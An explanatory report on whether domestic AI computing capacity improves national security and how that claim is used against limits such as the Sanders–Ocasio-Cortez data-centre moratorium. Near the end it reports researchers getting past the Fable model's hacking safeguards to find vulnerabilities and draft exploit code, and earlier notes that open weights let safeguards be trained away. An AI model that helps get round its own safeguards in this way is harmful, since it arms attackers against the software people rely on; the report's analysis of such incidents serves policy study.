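# Does domestic AI computing capacity make a country safer? The claim and its use against limits on AI

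## What domestic AI compute is and what it could protect

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with high-capacity power and cooling. Since 2023 dozens of governments have backed such facilities in their own countries. Many of them, and many of the companies that sell to them, say that a country with its own chips, data centres and AI models is more secure than one without. Some also argue that limits on AI would therefore endanger any country that adopted them.

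The first claim combines several possible benefits. Domestic compute might protect a country if a foreign government or supplier cuts off its access to AI. It might protect models and data from attack and theft. It might give the country an advantage over its rivals. It might also make the AI itself safer, since a government can inspect facilities on its territory. A data centre can provide one of these benefits without the others, depending on what its machines do and who controls them.

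### What the machines do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to a model, all of which require skilled people. Compute comes from chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. Researchers began to train AI on GPUs around 2010, and models grew much larger as a result.

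Training builds a model by processing a large amount of text or images and adjusting the model's parameters. A consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom recently trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, the main training run took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips from the American designer Nvidia. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users, and many copies can do this at once in many places. SK Telecom also published the weights of A.X K1, making it an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it without asking permission.

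A country can have the hardware to run AI models but not to train them. Researchers at Oxford counted the sites of nine large public cloud companies and found AI chips in 33 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 24 of these countries had hardware fit for training, while nine could only run models. Brazil was the only South American country with any of these chips, and South Africa the only African one. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats existing labels for such differences: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with neither capacity. The count leaves out smaller local providers, so countries in the Compute Desert probably have a little more hardware than it shows. A country in the Compute South depends on others for each new generation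 of models, however many it can run at home.

Compute attracts so much attention from governments partly because they can control it. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Large clusters of chips draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. An owner can physically keep other people from using a chip. Processing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a handful of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties. For example, a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so the owner may never notice.

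Sastry and colleagues concede that some dangerous systems, including specialised military ones, need little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount a given ability requires. Controlling compute helps a government control frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) and AI use at industrial scale, but it helps much less with other AI.

### Four questions inside the word "domestic"

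Domestic capacity, in the plainest sense, is AI compute located in a country, regardless of who owns, operates or supplies it. Compute sovereignty is more demanding. A state has it when it can decide who uses the compute it relies on and can keep that compute running even if another state objects. Politicians often announce domestic capacity and describe it as sovereignty.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three levels of domestic AI compute: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. For security, whoever runs a data centre day to day often matters more than its legal owner. The origin of the models matters too, since a wholly national data centre may run only foreign software. Whether a facility is "domestic" therefore depends on four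 things: where the machines are, who operates them, who supplies the chips, and who makes the models.

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud shows how much the answers can differ. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement sponsors the $3.54 billion project, which is meant to serve government offices and regulated industries. The machines are in Abu Dhabi, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The Emirates can choose among several models, and at least one Emirati project builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

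Having the data centre on its territory gives Abu Dhabi some control. Its own law applies inside the building, its police can enter, and a consultant on the project has promised that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate. But Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 775 data centres outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that international law also allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on this principle. As the London think tank Chatham House explains, the act lets American authorities compel companies with US headquarters to hand over data that they store in other countries. An American court could therefore order such a company to hand over data stored in Abu Dhabi.

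Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends largely on whether the company cooperates and on what the two governments have agreed. If the governments quarrelled seriously, though, Oracle would face orders from both, and Abu Dhabi would presumably struggle to keep the cloud running for long without Oracle's staff and software, or to replace ageing chips without Nvidia. Abu Dhabi therefore has domestic capacity but not full compute sovereignty. CNAS concludes more generally that countries that build at home to escape American cloud companies end up relying on another layer of American technology instead.

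Using domestic chips instead gives China more control over its AI compute, but much less of it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei also still depends on foreign memory, and if it cannot buy any, that figure could fall to perhaps 1% by 2028.

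No country has a fully satisfactory answer to all four questions. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sovereignty over every layer is infeasible for almost any country, and CNAS extends the point to the United States, which relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) accepts a weaker standard, operational control without "excessive" reliance on outsiders. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much reliance is excessive, which surely depends on the threat. A government worried about espionage should look first at the operator, while one that fears a long embargo should look at the chips.

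### Who holds the world's compute

Chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that has become the standard for comparison. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

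Epoch AI's latest estimates, dated October 27, 2026, put 72% of all AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, and roughly 18% in the rest of the world. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in Taiwan in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18%, but it relies more on weaker chips, partly because export controls legally restrict the sale of advanced ones to it.

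These estimates come mostly from customs records. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging (final assembly) in Taiwan and then cross a border where customs agencies keep statistics. For China, Epoch adds an estimate of domestic production.

Smuggling is the obvious weakness. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, and its middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Signs of smuggling sometimes appear in customs records. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two writers independently estimated China's compute, one by adding up supply and the other by working back from what Chinese models must consume. Both arrived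 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, but they vouch for the total only within an order of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China had 15%. These older figures still circulate and are the source of the common statement that the two countries hold 90%. Epoch AI based them on a list of known GPU clusters rather than a count of chips shipped, so the difference between 15% and the newer figure of 10% does not show that China's share fell by a third.

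These shares all describe location, the first of the four questions, and ownership is distributed differently. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it from anywhere, and most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train on. The unit is also imperfect because it measures raw operations, while inference also depends on things like memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over a year in which raw compute grew only 2.6 times.

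### What governments are building, and why

Outside the two leading countries, the best record of public effort is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026. It lists government-backed projects that explicitly tie AI to national strategic interests and put material public investment into domestic compute, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, and four in five of those were infrastructure, such as data centres or schemes that give researchers access to chips.

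The total excludes the United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, and purely private construction everywhere. It also counts each project once, whatever its size, so a French installation with 112 accelerators counts as much as one in Abu Dhabi with 4,000. Just two countries, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, though CNAS has to combine announcements with actual spending in that figure. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

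Governments give many reasons for wanting domestic AI compute. CNAS groups them under security, the economy, culture and autonomy, and notes that these overlap. Chatham House gives a longer list, with cases. Britain's 2025 defence review calls advanced AI essential to the next generation of defence. A Canadian government paper of November 2025 warned that another country's legal claims could put data stored in Canada at risk. Japan wants higher productivity as its workforce shrinks, Indonesia wants models that handle its languages, and South Korea's lead strategist has spoken of freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the United States and China. Only those two countries aim to dominate frontier AI.

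A good part of this has little to do with security. A cluster that Japan justifies by its labour shortage may be an excellent investment, but its success would not show that Japan had become harder to coerce. Some governments that fear foreign control accept worse technology to avoid it. About 40% of the model projects in the index now start from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model, because their sponsors worry about losing access. All of these models lag far behind the frontier, but they are good enough for some work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and it does so better than one of Meta's models.

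### Security, safety and restraint

Many national strategies have "safe" and "secure" in their titles, but the two words mean different things. Security means protecting a state and its people from hostile action, including coercion, attack and theft. Safety means protection from harm that AI systems cause through accident, loss of control or misuse.

The same measure can increase security while reducing safety. Suppose a ministry has been using a foreign company's model over the internet and switches to an open-weight model on its own machines. No foreign government can now order the service shut off, so the ministry is more secure against coercion. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, correct a dangerous fault or withdraw the model, and anyone with access to the weights can train away its safeguards. Unless the ministry takes over the developer's safety work, the system is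 less safe than before.

Governments tend to see the risk of losing access to foreign AI more clearly than the large-scale dangers of AI that cross borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, describes what happened after the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. The episode drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch". Cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks or rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about sovereignty, and many of the countries concerned regard them as remote.

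Restraint means deliberate limits on building, training, releasing or using AI. Limits on construction stop or slow data centres, usually through a moratorium, which halts construction until stated conditions are met. The idea has supporters, and many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 ran in opposition to data centres, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Limits on training apply to new models. Sastry and colleagues discuss caps enforced by restricting the connections between chips, and arrangements in which several parties must consent before a risky training run can start. A milder version is pacing, which keeps frontier development below its maximum speed while people continue to deploy AI. Limits on release keep a finished model, or its weights, from the public, as with the block on Fable. Limits on use forbid some applications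 of a model or its use in some places, as when German authorities moved to have the Chinese model DeepSeek removed from app stores over data protection.

A state can adopt any of these regardless of what other states do, or it can make them conditional, for example with a cap on training that lapses if a rival exceeds it. Several states can also agree on them by treaty.

These limits affect domestic capacity to different degrees. A moratorium on data centres directly reduces the compute a country will have in a few years. A cap on training leaves every existing chip in place and free for inference, and a ban on one application may not affect the hardware at all. The limits also differ in how easily a rival could verify compliance. Inspectors can find a large cluster by its power use and estimate what it could train. They would find it much harder to establish what a defence ministry does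 with a model it already has.

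## The argument against restraint, premise by premise

Politicians and companies that oppose a limit on AI for security reasons usually give only part of their argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. Domestic AI capacity makes the country more secure.
2. The proposed limit would reduce that capacity.
3. The country's rivals would not limit themselves.
4. The security lost would outweigh the safety gained.

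The conclusion is that the country should reject the limit.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* makes most of this argument in a few sentences. It argues that American ambitions depend on "secure, domestic computing capacity", which needs constant investment in data centres. It adds that China will not stop building while Americans debate, so a moratorium would weaken national security.

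### What follows if a premise fails

If the first premise is false, the limit does not reduce security, though it may cost money. The premise also has to be true of the particular capacity that the limit would remove. A country with a single government data centre might lose its only protection against a foreign cut-off by closing it. But the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would hardly become vulnerable to a cut-off by building fewer data centres next year. An American who relies on the first premise must therefore have some other benefit in mind, usually an advantage over China.

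If the second premise is false, as it is for a ban on one application of AI, the argument does not apply to the limit. Opponents of such a ban can reply that it still slows companies down, but that is a claim about model capability or deployment and needs separate evidence.

The third premise matters mainly when the benefit is an advantage over rivals, because a country's relative position need not change if its rivals accept the same limit. The premise matters less when the benefit is protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers. A country that closed its only data centre would depend on those suppliers even if all its rivals closed theirs too.

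If only the fourth premise is false, the limit makes the country less secure but is still worth adopting. To defend this premise properly, a speaker needs to estimate how dangerous AI is, and few do. Those who think the danger is imaginary don't need an estimate, because in their view the limit has no benefit that could make up for a loss of security.

Refuting a premise doesn't show that a limit is wise, of course. It could still be expensive, badly drafted or useless.

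The argument has a strong and a weak version. The strong version rejects every limit, so its premises must hold even for a treaty that rivals have signed and for a rule that affects no hardware, and one counterexample defeats it. People rarely state it outright, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes White House advisers with ties to the technology industry as wanting to move ahead "without limits". The weak version rejects only limits that a country would adopt alone and that would make it lose its lead in compute, model capability or deployment. This version is much easier to defend, and some people who are very worried about AI accept it.

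American opponents of regulation have used one version or the other for years. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument in the AI policy publication Transformer. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in April 2025 that losing the AI race to China was the biggest "existential threat" to the United States, the Washington Examiner reported in *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. That September, Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

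### The data-centre moratorium bill

The argument applies most directly to a halt on building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed a national moratorium in December 2025. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill on March 25, 2026.

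The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre, including projects already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts designed for liquid cooling or for server racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each, regardless of what the machines are used for.

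The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to approve AI products before their release, preventing AI from displacing workers, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. One of those laws would have to end the ban expressly. Data centres built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could veto them.

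Existing data centres could keep running. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", and its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so a court might decide that operators could not replace old chips with new ones. In that case American compute would stop growing almost immediately and then shrink as chips failed. Even on a generous reading, the second premise is plainly true of this bill.

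The bill's sponsors answer the third premise in section 4. From the day the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires at home. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet.

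The clause would slow China down without stopping it. Chinese companies would lose legal access to American chips but could still build with Huawei's, of which there are far fewer. The export ban would at first hit Britain and Japan as well as China, because probably no country has comparable laws on all of product approval, job losses, wealth sharing and union labour. Many government-backed projects in other countries run on Nvidia chips, so this American limit on AI would be the kind of cut-off their sponsors are trying to guard against.

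The bill also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the industry leaders who have called for "reasonable pauses". Both said in 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in, which is close to the weak version of the argument against restraint. The bill's moratorium, however, would begin whatever other countries did.

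Support grew over the year. In June, more than 500 organisations wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium, though their letter named no bill, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version later that month with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On November 17, two weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members called for the bill to pass. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) notes that McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee and Pingree is in line to chair a spending subcommittee.

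Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected the idea, and their objections have mostly been about China. Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" and, according to The Washington Times (2026), "a complete capitulation". Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, writing "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). He also said that "A moratorium is China First" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" and would let China move quicker (The Washington Times, 2026).

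These replies assume the first premise and depend on the third. They may well be right that China would continue building, but talk of surrender ignores the export clause, which would at least make building harder. A good reply would estimate how much compute each country would have after, say, three years of both the moratorium and the export ban.

Other critics object, more persuasively, that the bill would do little for safety. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026) argues that people who were really concerned about AI safety would propose measures such as model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This objection supports the fourth premise because it reduces the expected safety gain. Companies could still use every existing chip to train more dangerous models during the moratorium, although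 the bill tries to use the halt to force Congress to require approval before release.

Even so, the fourth premise does not settle whether this bill is justified, because it compares security only with safety. Pingree complained of energy costs, strain on the grid and pollution, and the 500 organisations also focused mostly on energy, water and the environment. An opponent who established all four premises would still have to show that the lost security outweighed the bill's benefits in these areas too.

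### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI, and the heads of several rival AI companies agreed with him.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. "We're leading China in AI", he told reporters in Ireland, and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. In a social media post on September 14, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both statements and a television interview with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that if Congress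 rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience "It's a hoax" and said robots would not be taking over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied the same day that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, Hong Kong's etnet reported in *特朗普網上連發6帖批評：「AI減速論」是騙局* (2026).

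On September 22 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he proposed to rename "super intelligence". He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the passage at length, including his promise that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". Earlier that day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

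When Trump calls the danger a hoax, he is in effect defending the fourth premise, because a limit that prevents no harm is not worth any loss of security. But he doesn't hold the strong version consistently. His remarks about guardrails and law enforcement conflict with it, and Roytburg (2026) points out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that his administration also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The government evidently thinks some limits are compatible with winning, at least when it imposes them itself.

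The UN speech goes further than the weak version in one respect, though, because it rejects international limits as well as unilateral ones. The third premise can't justify that. If the problem with a limit is that China would not adopt it, an enforceable agreement that binds China would solve that. Trump would need another reason to refuse one, perhaps that China would cheat, or that a country already ahead gains more by continuing to race. "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests the second reason, but Trump has not explained what winning means. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, takes it to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If winning means market share, a cap on training the riskiest new models might not hurt America much, since its companies could keep selling the models they already have.

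Sacks's own reply to Amodei and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is hard to reconcile with the argument. He told them to "go ahead" and slow down, without waiting for anyone's permission, if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But if a slowdown by the leading American companies would let China win the race, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it.

China would not necessarily refuse every limit. The day after Trump's speech, its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an essay by a scholar of international relations and technology, takes this as a reason for optimism. It also argues that a slowdown in America would slow China down, because Chinese developers rely on American models to train their own. But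 Roytburg reports that when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the assembly, neither China nor the United States joined them. China's speeches are decent evidence that it would negotiate, but much weaker evidence that it would accept inspections or a cap.

### Overriding state laws

Competition with China also figures in arguments over who in America may regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, made the same argument against state regulation in general. Its chief executive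 said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", discouraged state regulation. In March 2026, a few days before the moratorium bill appeared, the White House urged Congress to "preempt state AI laws" it considered too burdensome, so that federal law would override them.

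The argument is much weaker against state AI laws than against a moratorium, because most of these laws do not reduce domestic computing capacity. Requiring a safety test before a model is released, for example, does not reduce the number of chips in California. The test does cost money and may delay the model, so a defender can replace the second premise with the claim that state laws would erode America's lead in model capability. They might, but that depends on how long the tests take and how far ahead American models are, and neither figure appears in slogans about a patchwork of state laws.

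Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty different sets of rules. That complaint supports a single federal standard, which Congress could make as strict as any state's. To justify weaker rules overall, the administration needs the third premise, which is partly false in this case. China imposed its first major set of AI regulations in 2021, and its developers have had to comply ever since, though some of those rules exist to censor political topics rather than to make AI safe.

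### When a lead is supposed to buy safety

The argument so far has treated safety as something a country might give up for security. In another version, a limit on AI would sacrifice both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, and he considered this the most dangerous period. He argued that a country barely ahead in model capability would have to rush through it for fear of its rivals, while one with a comfortable lead could use some of its lead time to make the systems safe. He therefore wanted America to build as fast as possible, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants.

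Officials have since adopted simpler forms of the idea. The day after Amodei's appeal, Trump said winning would help address the risks of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard.

This version makes the fourth premise much easier to defend, because it leaves no trade-off to assess. But it works only if the leading country at some point slows down and uses its lead for safety work, since the lead adds no safety otherwise. Aschenbrenner's reasoning therefore supports later limits rather than none, and it cannot support the strong version. Anyone who uses it against a limit today should be able to say what would make them accept one and who would decide that the time had come.

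### Criticism of race language

Some scholars object to describing AI as a race at all. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI as one. They argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the language also reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI.

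Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy. They argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its plans concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. They wrote that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation. According to Transformer's history, whose author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Chinese state has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a crash programme would require, although the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said that they want to build AGI.

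The usual reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and he finds little sign of an arms-control agreement to restrain the second (Ferguson 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that competition between the countries is "inevitable for now". A defender can also drop the word "race" without weakening the argument, because the third premise is only that rivals would not limit themselves.

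The reply is correct about the word, but the facts behind the criticism still bear on the third premise, and their effect depends on which limit is proposed. If China's government mainly wants AI in its factories and offices, it might agree to a cap on the very largest training runs, which would interfere little with its plans. It would have much more reason to refuse a halt to data centres, which it needs to run AI for those workplaces.

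Talk of a race can also help make the premise true. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One anecdote is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because officials in Beijing can use the third premise as easily as officials in Washington.

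He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, suggest that a two-sided picture may misrepresent how AI capabilities are distributed around the world. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, have no lead over China to lose, so if either government opposes a limit on security grounds, it needs another reason, such as the fear of a cut-off.

### Speakers who stand to profit

Many people who make the argument would gain financially if it prevailed. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* cited an advocacy group's analysis of the financial disclosure form filed by Burgum, who leads the White House's work on AI infrastructure. The analysis found that he has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies. His department called any suggestion that this influences his decisions "completely unsupported". According to ProPublica's *Democrats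 in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, Burgum said that his finances were "clean as a whistle" and that he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI.

The New Republic's *Trump Official Doug Burgum Has Been Pushing Data Centers for a Reason* suggests that these investments, rather than any worry about China, may explain his enthusiasm. Even if they do, his shares have no bearing on whether China would continue building during an American moratorium. People can also invest in something because they already believe in it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Someone who sincerely expected a huge expansion of compute would invest in the same things.

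The other side makes the same accusation. Sacks told the companies asking for a slowdown that their motives were not "purely altruistic", since they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect an established company from newer rivals. Transformer, which criticizes the industry's motives, discloses that its own main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Nearly everyone in this debate has some financial interest, so that alone can't show that a claim is false.

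A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Anyone with the figures can check Burgum's claims about American and Chinese data centres. A company's claims about its unreleased models, or about a rival's secret programme, are much harder to check, so the company's interest is a good reason to insist on evidence. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

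## Protection from being cut off by another state

Protection from a foreign cut-off has the best recent evidence of any claimed benefit of domestic compute. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two frontier models. Allies lost access as completely as rivals did, and at first Americans lost it too.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

Many economic networks run through a few hubs that everybody has to use. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state with power over such a hub can coerce the people who depend on it. It can shut them out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what they send through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were the infrastructure of the internet and the messaging system that banks use for payments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to AI, where nearly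 everyone who wants to use the technology has to go through a few firms in one or two countries.

How fast a cut-off takes effect depends on whether a country buys chips or cloud services from abroad. A government that controls chip exports can block new deliveries, as the United States has done with sales of its best chips to China, but chips already delivered will keep working for years. The seller also learns little about what the customer computes on them. A cloud company can lock a customer out within hours, sometimes for its own reasons, as when Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. The cloud company also holds the customer's data, which American authorities can demand from American companies under the CLOUD Act.

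Models that people use over the internet are at least as exposed, because the developer can turn them off immediately and every question passes through its servers. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That is a sensible safety measure, but a foreign ministry that used Fable would have left a month of its questions with an American company.

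### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its filters blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find flaws in software before attackers did. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos that month, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

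On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds also lost access, because the order applied to the models' supplier, not the cloud providers.

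The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger was real. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic called the bypass minor and said that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report of another possible motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back on sale, but others could at least test its claim about weaker models, whereas the letter gave no details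 of the danger.

Lawyers doubted whether the government could do this. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority plausible but noted that nobody had ever enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreigner. The essay also questions whether remote use is an export, since users receive answers but never see the weights. A June 23 lawsuit made a similar argument. By then customers had been without the models for 11 days, so a good legal case would have been little help to anyone who needed them in the meantime.

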